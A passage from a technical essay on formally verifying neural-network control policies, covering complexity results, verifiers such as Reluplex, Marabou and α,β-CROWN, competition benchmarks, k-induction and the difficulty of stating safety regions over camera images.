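| Inputs | Greatest possible number of pieces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 529 |
| 8 | 15,033,173 |
| 32 or more | 4,294,967,296 |

The last number is 2³², the number of combinations of modes that 32 ReLUs can have, so going from 32 pixels to 28,224 cannot raise it. A second hidden layer of 32 ReLUs can divide each piece again in the same way, so a ReLU network of the lander policy's shape has at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ pieces. The same two layers on a camera image could have up to 2⁶⁴ pieces, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, which is much larger but still far below 2¹⁰²⁴.

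More pixels can also leave more ReLUs undecided. If every input can vary by 0.01 and every weight is 0.1, a unit's sum can move by 0.008 in either direction with eight inputs, but by about 1 with 1,024. Many ReLUs that would stay in one mode with eight inputs can therefore switch with 1,024, and the solver may have to try both modes. Units with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, which reduces this effect but doesn't usually remove it.

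A smaller region takes less time to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a solver for ReLU networks on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They asked whether a network's advice stays the same when every input moves by up to some distance from a given point. For one point, the proof took 14,560 seconds at a distance of 0.1 and 6 seconds at 0.01.

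Even a query with few inputs can be hard, as tests on these networks showed. Katz and colleagues gave general-purpose solvers four hours for each of eight simple queries about two of the networks. Z3 and another SMT solver, CVC4, answered none, although the networks have fewer inputs than the lander policy. Katz and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and to the use of exact arithmetic, which is slow. In the APL check, Z3 had to handle only 32 hidden units and a tiny cube of states at a time.

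### Bounds that widen with depth

Depth causes a separate problem for interval evaluation. The units in a layer depend on the same inputs, but interval evaluation bounds each unit independently, so the looseness seen earlier with tanh(2x) − tanh(x) can arise again at every layer.

A pair of layers, with nonlinear functions omitted because the effect doesn't depend on them, shows how the error builds up. The inputs a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b, and the second computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, which are a and b again. Interval evaluation gives a range of −2 to 2 for u and v, and the same range for each output, which is twice the true range. This happens because it treats u and v as independent, although v must be 0 when u is 2. After ten such pairs of layers, the true outputs still lie between −1 and 1, but the calculated range is −1,024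 to 1,024.

The solver can correct this overestimate by splitting the input ranges. Each time it halves the ranges of a and b, the calculated range of an output also halves in width. To match the width of the true range, it has to cut each input's range into 1,024 pieces, which makes about a million boxes for two inputs. If a deep network needed the same precision for each of 1,024 pixels, the number of boxes would have 3,083 digits.

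Depth thus determines how finely the solver must split each input's range, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This example needs splitting only because the bounds are loose. A method that kept u and v as expressions in a and b would get the exact range without splitting.

### What the NP-completeness proofs concern

Tighter bounds can't make every query easy. Katz and colleagues proved that ReLU verification is NP-complete. The loosened problem that dReal solves is also NP-complete. An algorithm that solved every query of either kind in polynomial time could also solve Boolean satisfiability in polynomial time.

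The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input with the value 1 or 0. Each clause, such as "A or B or not C", becomes a small calculation with one ReLU:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result for each clause is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds these results, and the query is whether the total can equal the number of clauses. An input that produces this total is an assignment that makes the whole formula true.

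The inputs of a network can take any value in a range, however, and with a = b = 0.5 and c = 1 the clause above also gives 1. The construction therefore needs an extra part that excludes values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange found that the part Katz and colleagues used for this excludes nothing. They replaced it with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½)

which equals ½ at x = 0 and x = 1 and is smaller everywhere in between. They also closed a gap in the argument that a proposed solution is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had not shown that a solution can always be written with a reasonable number of digits, and Sälzer and Lange proved that it can.

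The repaired proof still works for a network with one hidden layer and one output. A formula with k variables and m clauses becomes a network with k inputs and 2k + m ReLUs. A network with 6,048 ReLUs that takes a 32-by-32 frame as input could encode a formula with 1,024 variables and 4,000 clauses. Inputs and neurons increase together in this construction, so the proof doesn't show that the pixels themselves are the obstacle.

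Verification remains hard in the worst case even when the search is limited to a small region. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any region that extends in every input direction, however small.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, separated the effects of inputs and layers. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, one can list all the linear pieces and solve a linear program on each. The time is

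n^((ℓ−1)d)

times a polynomial in the size of the problem. With d and ℓ fixed, this is polynomial in the width n, but every extra input adds ℓ − 1 to the exponent. Froese and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that Boolean satisfiability takes exponential time. They also show that the problem is NP-hard with a single input if the number of layers may grow.

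| Fixed | Free to grow | Worst case | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ReLUs | Inputs | Polynomial time | Sälzer and Lange |
| Inputs and layers | Width | Polynomial time, with a power that rises with inputs and layers | Froese and colleagues |
| One hidden layer | Inputs and width | NP-hard | Sälzer and Lange |
| One input | Layers | NP-hard | Froese and colleagues |

These results concern worst-case networks, which training may never produce. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added small random errors to every weight and bias of such a network. He proved that no algorithm can answer all the resulting queries correctly in polynomial time on average, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The hard cases therefore don't depend only on exact coincidences between weights, which a little noise would destroy.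 He also states that the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

The ACAS Xu experiments suggest that trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved one property for 41 such networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, and often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough. The proofs still took almost three hours per network on average, and the solver timed out on four other networks.

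### Time steps

A closed-loop query can exhaust a solver even when the state is small and there is no camera. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues used iSAT3, an interval-based SMT solver like dReal, to check a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The state has four variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of turn.

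Unrolling means copying the network and the law of motion into the formula for each step. The law of motion here is a pair of differential equations, which iSAT3 cannot handle directly. Scheibler and colleagues approximated them with ten rounds of calculation for each 20-millisecond step, which produced over 400 constraints and as many extra variables for intermediate results.

They then added special functions to the solver, which calculate the network's action and the next state directly. The formula now needed only five variables per step, the four state variables and the force on the cart. With limits of 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes, the times for a simple property were:

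| Steps | Motion covered | Plain formula | With special functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 2 s | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 0.04 s | 95 s | 0.4 s |
| 3 | 0.06 s | 660 s | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 0.08 s | timeout | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 0.2 s | out of memory | 0.7 s |
| 500 | 10 s | out of memory | 75 s |

Every row has the same four state variables, so their number can't explain the failures or the improvement. The intermediate results filled the memory. For a property that required more reasoning from outputs back to inputs, Scheibler and colleagues report results only up to ten steps, and they write that the method still handles only very basic safety properties.

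Rounding also causes problems in long runs. The solver rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that it never loses a solution, and over many operations the ranges can become too wide to be useful. Scheibler and colleagues used 1,024-bit numbers instead of the usual 64-bit ones for 500 steps. Greater precision reduces rounding error, but it would not narrow the ranges of a and b in the earlier example, which were too wide even with exact arithmetic.

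With a camera, the formula for each step would also contain at least 1,024 pixel values, so 100 steps would add over 100,000. The formula must also include the constraint that consecutive inputs to an Atari policy share three of their four stacked frames. Otherwise, the solver will consider sequences of images that could never occur.

### What better algorithms can change

Better algorithms can do much to tighten loose bounds and simplify wasteful formulas. For three steps of the cart-pole problem, the special functions made the solver over 1,600 times faster without changing what it checked. A solver can also leave each pixel's range unsplit and split only on ReLUs that could still be either active or inactive. More pixels then mean larger linear programs and perhaps more undecided ReLUs, but the solver no longer has to check 2¹⁰²⁴ boxes. Time steps are harder to remove. Genin and colleagues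 avoided unrolling only because they could calculate the critical states from the law of motion.

Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, every exact verifier will need more than polynomial time on some networks. More such cases are possible among larger networks, and image policies tend to be large. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained policies are among these cases.

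The solver needs a definition of the region U, and no algorithm can supply one if it is missing. For the braking car, ranges of distance and speed define U. The corresponding set of images contains every frame the camera could produce in those situations, and for a real camera, no exact formula describes that set. The set may have far fewer dimensions than a frame has pixels. If only the distance to the lorry changed, that one number would determine the whole frame, and Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that high-dimensional data lies close to a low-dimensional surface. A solver can use this structure only if the query describes the surface.

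One can instead let every pixel vary slightly around a recorded frame, which is easy to write as a formula. The resulting set includes noise patterns that no road would produce, and it leaves out images of the same road at dusk. Even if a solver instantly proved that the policy brakes for every image in the set, the proof would not cover driving at dusk.

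## Verifiers built for neural networks

Verifiers built for neural networks can split on ReLUs instead of pixel ranges, and they leave most ReLUs unsplit. They first compute bounds on each ReLU's sum over the region U. In the 20-metre braking query, the sum 3v − d lies between 10 and 45, so the ReLU always outputs the sum unchanged and the query is an ordinary linear program. Such a ReLU is called stable. A ReLU is unstable if its bounds allow both positive and negative sums, and only unstable ReLUs may need splitting.

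A function with one unstable ReLU is enough to compare the methods:

y = ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1

For positive x this equals x/2 and for negative x it equals −x/2, so the true range of y is 0 to 0.5. Interval evaluation gives −0.5 to 1.5 because it treats the two terms as independent.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It gives each ReLU two variables, the sum z and the output h. It first uses the simplex method to search for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, ignoring the requirement that h = max(0, z). If a ReLU violates that requirement, Reluplex changes z or h to fix it, then uses the simplex method to repair any linear condition that the change breaks. If the same ReLU needs repeated fixes, Reluplex splits the query into a case with z ≥ 0 and h = z and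 a case with z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

If the braking region extends to 40 metres, 3v − d can be as low as −10 and the ReLU becomes unstable. The simplex method might produce d = 40, v = 10, z = −10 and h = 3, which satisfy every linear condition but violate h = ReLU(z). Reluplex can fix this by changing h to 0. The condition h < 5 still holds, so Reluplex returns Sat without splitting the ReLU into cases.

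Suppose instead that we ask whether y can reach 0.6 in the one-ReLU function. The values x = 0 and h = 0.6 satisfy the linear conditions, but no series of repairs can also satisfy the link, so Reluplex has to split the ReLU into its active and inactive cases. In both cases y is at most 0.5, which proves Unsat. In a large network the splits form a tree, but the cases chosen at a few splits are often enough to contradict the linear conditions, and the solver can then drop every combination that contains them. This is how Reluplex could handle ACAS Xu while splitting on only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

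Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) describe it as an SMT-based engine for networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLUs. One of the networks they wanted to check used tanh, which is not piecewise linear, so they trained a similar network with ReLUs and checked that one. Their result therefore applies to the replacement, not to the original. Checking Serrano and Warren's lander policy with Marabou in 2019 would have raised the same problem.

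### Mixed-integer encodings

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, and it can express an unstable ReLU exactly. Let the sum z lie between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, and let a be either 0 or 1. The conditions on the output h are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The constraints for an unstable ReLU with input z and output h force h = z when a binary variable a is 1, and h = 0 when a is 0. A query about a whole network needs one such variable for each unstable ReLU, and general-purpose optimisation software can solve the query.

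The software first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For the one-ReLU function, l is −1 and u is 1, so the last two conditions become h ≤ a and h ≤ x + 1 − a. Adding them gives h ≤ (x + 1)/2, so y ≤ 0.5. Averaging the first two conditions gives h ≥ x/2, so y ≥ 0. These bounds are the exact range, found without deciding whether a is 0 or 1. On a larger network, the computed range is usually wider than the true one. The software then fixes a at 0 and at 1 for one ReLU after another, which amounts to the same case split that Reluplex makes.

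The encoding works better with tight limits l and u. If a crude calculation put x between −3 and 3, the upper line would be (x + 3)/2 and the proved limit on y would be 1.5 instead of 0.5. Mixed-integer methods also need piecewise-linear units. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as restricted to relatively shallow networks.

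### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

Solving linear programs for a network with millions of weights takes a long time. A family of methods called CROWN gets similar limits from a direct calculation. For an unstable ReLU, it encloses the graph between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

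In the one-ReLU function, the upper line is again (x + 1)/2, which gives y ≤ 0.5. The lower line gives y ≥ αx − x/2 = (α − 0.5)x, and how useful that is depends on the slope:

| Slope α | Proved lower limit on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 |

Every slope gives a valid limit, but only 0.5 gives the exact minimum here. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the ReLU's output. For example, it is 0 for ReLU(x) on its own and 1 for ReLU(x) − x. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. It can stop at any point, because a badly chosen slope makes the limit looser but still valid.

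In a deep network the calculation runs backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with one of its lines. For a lower limit on the output, it uses the lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer, and continues until only a linear function of the inputs is left. Because it carries expressions instead of ranges, it would get the exact range of −1 to 1 for the ten pairs of layers where interval evaluation gave ±1,024. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Each layer's lines need limits l and u, which the verifier can get by running the same calculation on the network up to that layer.

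The last step explains why thousands of pixels are no longer fatal. The result is a limit of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. If every pixel may differ by up to ε from a recorded frame c, the smallest value of this expression is

a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

A frame with 1,024 pixels adds 1,024 terms to a sum, whereas halving every pixel's range would produce 2¹⁰²⁴ boxes. Each extra pixel adds only one term, but it also adds to the amount subtracted, which can make the proof fail.

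The same idea works for any function that can be enclosed between straight lines. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN supports operations including tanh, sine, exponentials, logarithms, multiplication and division, so it could accept a policy like the lander's without retraining.

### Branch and bound on a GPU

One pass often leaves a gap, even with the best slopes. Take a function with two ReLUs:

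w = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1

w rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The lowest upper bound the lines can give is 0.75, with a slope of 0.25 for the second ReLU. Because 0.6 is below that bound, the bound can't rule out that w reaches 0.6.

Splitting on the first ReLU settles it. If x is at most 0, the second ReLU is inactive too and w is 0. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs x, the limits on the second ReLU's input sum shrink to ±0.5, and a slope of 0.5 gives w ≤ 0.5. The split stabilises the first ReLU in both cases and the second when x is at most 0. Alternating between splitting and bounding in this way is called branch and bound.

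Splitting on a hidden ReLU is difficult because the condition "this sum is at least 0" cuts diagonally through the box of inputs. α,β-CROWN handles the condition with a multiplier, the β in its name, so the box can stay as it is. In the first example, the case x ≥ 0 leaves y = x/2, whose minimum over the whole box from −1 to 1 is −0.5. Since x can't be negative in this case, subtracting βx for a positive β can't raise the value, so x/2 − βx is still a valid lower limit. With β = 0.5, it equals 0 everywhere, which is the exact minimum for this case. The verifier tunes these multipliers along with the slopes.

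Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because every case needs the same arithmetic. According to Li and colleagues, one GPU can process tens of thousands of cases at once. The verifier first uses gradients to search for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, it stops. That input is a concrete violation in the network, whereas dReal's answers can be spurious. If it finds none, it runs one bounding pass without splits and then starts branch and bound.

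Splitting the inputs still makes sense when there are few of them. α,β-CROWN can choose the input with the largest product of |aᵢ| and range width, because that input contributes most to the looseness. To verify a constraint on the lander, it would have to show that at every state some other action scores higher than the forbidden one. Li and colleagues handle such an "or" by bounding all the alternatives together and discarding a box as soon as one of them is certain to hold throughout it.

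These verifiers are no longer clearly distinct from SMT solvers. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, computes bounds on the network's values but organises its search as an SMT solver does. When a combination of splits fails, it records the reason as a new logical clause, which lets it skip other branches of the search tree that would fail for the same reason.

### Image networks in the yearly competition

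VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared such tools every year since 2020, and its organisers scheduled the 2026 edition for July in Lisbon. The report on the previous edition is by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, third. The benchmarks included these networks, with ACAS Xu for comparison:

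| Network | Input values | Parameters | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s |
| Binary networks, traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s |

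The residual networks are roughly 2,000 times the size of the lander policy, which has 1,476 parameters. These networks classify images, but the query has the same form as a one-step query about a policy, with a wrong class in place of a forbidden action. The verifier checks whether changing every pixel by up to a small amount can change the predicted class. For the vision transformers, that amount is 1/255 of the brightness range, one step on the usual scale for digital images.

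The tools did not necessarily solve every query for each entry in the table. For the CIFAR-100 networks, though, the benchmark excluded every image for which plain CROWN could prove the property without splitting, so some queries about networks with over two million parameters and 3,072 inputs are easy for a modern verifier. These networks were also trained using CROWN's bounds, which tends to make the bounds tight. An image policy of the same size trained only for reward could be much harder to verify.

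The ranking is also relative. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however few queries it solved, so α,β-CROWN's first place doesn't show that it solved most of the images. A query on a large image may also vary only a small part of it. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but some of its queries let only one pixel vary.

The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites an existing network as an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs. The query becomes harder to prove, even though the inputs and the property stay the same. This supports the previous section's argument that the number of pixels isn't the main obstacle for a verifier that splits on ReLUs.

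A verifier is a program and may have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a correct one. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. But nobody would notice if all the tools wrongly declared the same network safe. Two benchmarks guard against this by using networks for which the answers are known. SoundnessBench consists entirely of networks with a deliberately hidden violation, so any Unsat probably indicates a bug. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas, half of which have no solution, into networks, using constructions like those in the NP-completeness proofs. I would still want to know how a tool handles rounding before relying on a proof with a tiny margin. PyRAT's developers say their tool stays sound under floating-point arithmetic.

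### dReal and α,β-CROWN on control problems

VNN-COMP tests single decisions. It covers open-loop properties of networks, whereas the category that Sasaki et al. (2026) report on in a companion competition, ARCH-COMP, covers the closed loop. Researchers have compared α,β-CROWN with dReal on closed-loop problems, usually using a Lyapunov function.

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. The number is 0 at the state where the system should come to rest, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every time step. If the system also stays inside the region where this holds, it must settle at the resting state. V can itself be a neural network, trained together with the policy. With f as the law of motion, the query is

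∃ s in U: V(f(s, policy(s))) ≥ V(s)

An Unsat answer applies to all future steps, although the formula contains only one copy of the policy and one of the law of motion. The resting state always satisfies the query because V is 0 there before and after the step. Close to it, the two sides are almost equal, so the check needs a small tolerance or a different treatment of that spot. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a version of α,β-CROWN that prioritises splits at the resting state, where the bounds have to be tightest.

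dReal used to have this field largely to itself because laws of motion contain sines, products and other nonlinear functions. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), α,β-CROWN's branch and bound had previously worked only for ReLU networks, and its developers had by then extended it to general nonlinear functions. The 2024 work on Lyapunov functions added trigonometric ones. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) then reported that verification with α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, which it calls the most commonly used verifier until then.

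That gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the difference between the two algorithms. The researchers had extended α,β-CROWN themselves for this purpose and had also found a way to avoid a slow repeated search during verification. α,β-CROWN also gets much of its speed from GPUs. The figure shows how much a user could gain by switching, but not how much of that gain comes from the linear bounds.

Despite this speed, verification still gets harder as state variables are added, because α,β-CROWN splits the state box in these problems just as dReal does. The largest systems that the same work could formally verify had six state variables, fewer than the lander's eight. On a grid with 285 divisions per axis, as in the APL collision-avoidance check, a 10,000-fold speed-up would offset the extra work of adding one variable, but not two.

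dReal is still the more general tool, because its method covers every computable function on a bounded region. α,β-CROWN can handle an operation only if someone has programmed suitable linear bounds for it, and it accepts only boxes as input regions. Engineers often need to check a curved region instead, such as all states where V is below some level. Li and colleagues handle this by checking a weaker statement on the surrounding box, that each state either lies outside the curved region or satisfies the condition. They write that their verifier can "in principle" handle many of the problems that dReal can, and far more scalably. They have an interest in this claim because they develop the verifier, but the 2025 measurements are consistent with it.

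### Unrolling and induction

Without a Lyapunov function, a verifier has to follow the policy through its successive decisions. Two tools from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, both built on Marabou, show the main ways of doing this. They date from 2019 and 2021, so their running times are outdated, but the methods are still used.

The earlier tool is Verily, by Kazak and colleagues. It unrolls the system, as Scheibler and colleagues did with the cart and pole, and checks whether a sequence of up to k states can begin in a permitted starting state and include a bad one. Kazak and colleagues ran it on a laptop with k = 2, which allows only one transition, but still found violations in two of their three test systems.

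One of the policies Kazak and colleagues checked with Marabou was Pensieve, which chooses the resolution at which to fetch the next few seconds of a streaming video. Its inputs are statistics such as recent download times, not images. They required it to choose the lowest resolution when downloads are slow and the highest when they are fast, and it broke both rules. Download time multiplied by download speed has to equal the size of the file, but Marabou can't express a product of two variables. They therefore fixed the download times and ran 160 separate queries for each rule, at about 40 seconds each. This found violations, but it could not have proved that none existed at other download times.

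A verifier can use k-induction to prove safety for any number of steps. The proof requires two Unsat results. The first shows that no permitted run contains a bad state among its first k states. The second shows that k safe states in a row are never followed directly by a bad one, wherever the sequence begins. Together, they rule out a first bad state at any later time.

The braking car from the first section can be proved safe this way. Cars start 60 to 100 metres away at a speed of 10, so the only speeds they can ever have are 10, 5 and 0. The second query allows any distance and any of these speeds:

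| Safe states before the collision | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sat | 5 m away at speed 10 |
| 2 | Sat | 12 m away at speed 10, then 2 m at speed 5 |
| 3 | Unsat | |

The examples are harmless because no car reaches those states. To be 12 metres away at a speed of 10, a car would have had to coast at 22 metres, but the policy brakes there. A query needs three states to take this into account. As no car can cover 60 metres in its first three seconds, the first query is Unsat as well, and no car ever collides.

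In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) built k-induction into whiRL 2.0. Their main example, Aurora, decides how fast a computer should send data over the Internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten decisions, and it has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. Amir and colleagues proved that if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. Such a property holds if the policy can't go k steps in a row without the desired action, and here the proof took a few seconds with k = 2. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. With k = 5, the formula contains five copies of the network, or 240 hidden ReLUs, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has.

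They also proved a property of Pensieve in about 20 minutes with k = 1. The property is weaker than the one Verily had found Pensieve to violate, so the two results don't conflict. It requires only that Pensieve prefer some other resolution to the highest when downloads are slow, not that it pick the lowest. The proof assumes download times between 4 and 15 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. Pensieve has 25 inputs, and neither team reports how many hidden units it has.

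For DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to machines, Amir and colleagues simplified the query by letting the inputs for current machine use take any value. This is an over-approximation, so an Unsat answer still proves the property for the real inputs. They proved that when all waiting jobs are identical, the policy always ranks starting the second job in the queue above waiting, even when every machine is full. Earlier checks had found only individual cases of this fault.

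whiRL 2.0 can also find some regions by itself, which Serrano and Warren had to do by hand. The user names a property and an input, and the tool narrows the input's range by binary search until the answer changes from Sat to Unsat. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, use a similar search to obtain the measurements that guide training in Reintrainer. Each step of the search costs a complete query.

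Both unrolling and induction need a description of which input can follow which. This is simple for Aurora, because nine of the ten past observations carry over to the next step and the new one consists of three numbers. For an Atari policy, each new frame has 7,056 pixel values, and the formula would have to specify which images the game could show next. Amir and colleagues chose their systems partly because the inputs are meaningful, handcrafted quantities rather than raw pixels. A condition such as "downloads are slow" can be written as a range for eight of Pensieve's inputs, but no range for any pixel expresses "the lorry is close".

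## Stating a safety constraint over images and video

Even an infinitely fast solver would need a formula for the region U, and nobody has one for the set of all frames that show a lorry five metres ahead. A frame depends on the weather and the rest of the scene as well as the distance.

Researchers therefore substitute a set of images that does have a formula. The proof covers the images in that set and no others.

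### Pixel boxes, parametrised changes and camera models

A pixel box starts from a recorded frame c and contains every image x that satisfies

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The radius of the box is ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 is one brightness level in a standard 8-bit image. Each pixel varies independently of its neighbours, so nearly all the images in the box look like the recorded frame with faint noise added.

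A parametrised change also starts from a recorded frame, but alters it through one or a few numbers. A change in lighting, for example, adds the same amount b to every pixel. If b ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the resulting images form a line, with b as the only free number. A pixel box would need a radius of 0.2 to contain that line, and it would then also contain frames with a strong checkerboard pattern. Blurring can be written as a blend (1 − t)·c + t·c′ of the sharp frame c and a blurred copy c′, with t as the free number. In both cases every pixel is a linear function of the free number, so an extra linear layer in front of the policy can compute the frame, and the verifier's query has only one input.

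Rotation takes more work because each pixel of the rotated frame gets its brightness from a point in the original that depends on the sine and cosine of the angle. The verifier has to enclose these curves between straight lines, which fit well only over a small range of angles, so it must split a large range into many pieces.

Altering a recorded frame can't fully reproduce a sideways shift of the camera. Sliding the picture moves everything by the same number of pixels, but when a real camera moves, nearby objects shift by more pixels than distant ones. Parts of the road that the lorry had hidden also come into view, and the recorded frame doesn't contain them.

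A camera model computes the frame from the state. The set then contains every image the model can produce from a state in U and any permitted values of latent inputs, such as lighting. Of these sets, only this one can express "five metres ahead" directly. Some researchers derive the model from geometry, and others train an image generator. Cai and colleagues use a generator and accept that a proof about its images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

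| Set | Images it contains | Free numbers for a 32-by-32 grey frame | Real images it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel box | One recorded frame with any pattern of changes up to ε | 1,024 | The same scene after a small movement or in different light |
| Parametrised change | One recorded frame with a chosen effect | One or a few | Any effect that nobody chose |
| Camera model | Every frame the model computes from U | The state variables and latents | Anything the model cannot draw |

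### A bar that moves by one pixel

A strip of eight pixels can show the problem with pixel boxes. The strip is black (0) except for a white bar (1) one pixel wide, which represents the lorry. The bar moves left as the lorry gets closer, and the policy should brake whenever the bar is at pixel 5 or further left.

| Bar position | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Pixel 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Pixel 4 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |

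Moving the bar by one pixel changes two pixels from one extreme to the other. A pixel box around the original strip contains the strip with the moved bar only if the box's radius is 1. At that radius, every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, so the box contains every possible image, including strips with the bar at pixel 8 and strips with no bar. Only a policy that always brakes could pass. With any smaller radius, the box leaves out the strip with the moved bar, so the proof doesn't cover even a one-pixel movement.

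A large certified radius can also belong to a bad policy. Suppose policy A brakes whenever pixel 3 is at least 0.5. With the bar at pixel 3, it brakes on every image in the box up to a radius of 0.5, which is 127 brightness steps. Yet it coasts as soon as the bar moves to pixel 4. Policy B instead computes the position

p = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + 8·x₈

and brakes if p is at most 5, which is correct for every position of the bar. But if the seven black pixels each brighten by ε, p rises from 3 to 3 + 33ε. The pixel-box proof therefore fails once ε exceeds 2/33, or about 0.06. Judged by radius, policy A is eight times as robust as policy B.

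A parametrised change correctly distinguishes the two policies. If the bar slides right by a fraction t of a pixel, and each pixel's value is the fraction of it that the bar covers, then pixel 3 has the value 1 − t and pixel 4 has the value t. Policy B computes p = 3 + t, which never exceeds 4, so it brakes throughout. Policy A coasts once t exceeds 0.5, so a verifier would return Sat for it.

The formula still has to cover the real movement. If the bar moves from pixel 3 to pixel 5, a straight blend of the first and last images shows two half-bright bars at the midpoint and never a full bar at pixel 4, so a proof about that blend would not cover the real movement. Adding the image with the bar at pixel 4 and allowing every blend of the three images gives a set containing all the real positions, along with some double bars. This set is an over-approximation, so an Unsat answer for it is valid.

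### Atari policies certified frame by frame

Most certificates for policies that receive frames use pixel boxes. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) adds a protective step, called CARRL, to a network that is already trained. CARRL assumes that noise or an attacker has changed the observation by at most ε, so the true observation lies in a box around the one received. At every decision, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's value for each action over the whole box, then takes the action with the highest bound.

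Suppose the network gives coasting a value of 10 and braking a value of 8, but elsewhere in the box coasting could drop to 2, while braking never drops below 7. The original policy would coast, but CARRL brakes because braking has the higher worst-case value. CARRL computes these worst-case values using linear bounds similar to CROWN's, because exact ones would take too long to compute during operation. Everett and colleagues tested it on pole balancing, pedestrian avoidance and the Atari game Pong.

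CARRL's certificate concerns the network's own estimate of future reward. If the network overrates coasting everywhere in the box, CARRL coasts too.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) changes the training instead. Its method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty for each training frame, based on the most that any other action's value could exceed the preferred action's value inside the pixel box. Computing that maximum exactly would be too slow, so one version of the method minimises an upper bound on it, derived from linear bounds. Minimising this bound also makes the trained network easier to certify.

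They report an action certification rate, the share of frames during play for which no image in the pixel box can change the policy's action. With a radius of 1/255, the version that uses linear bounds reached these results over 50 games:

| Game | Score without attack | Score under attack | Frames certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
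| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

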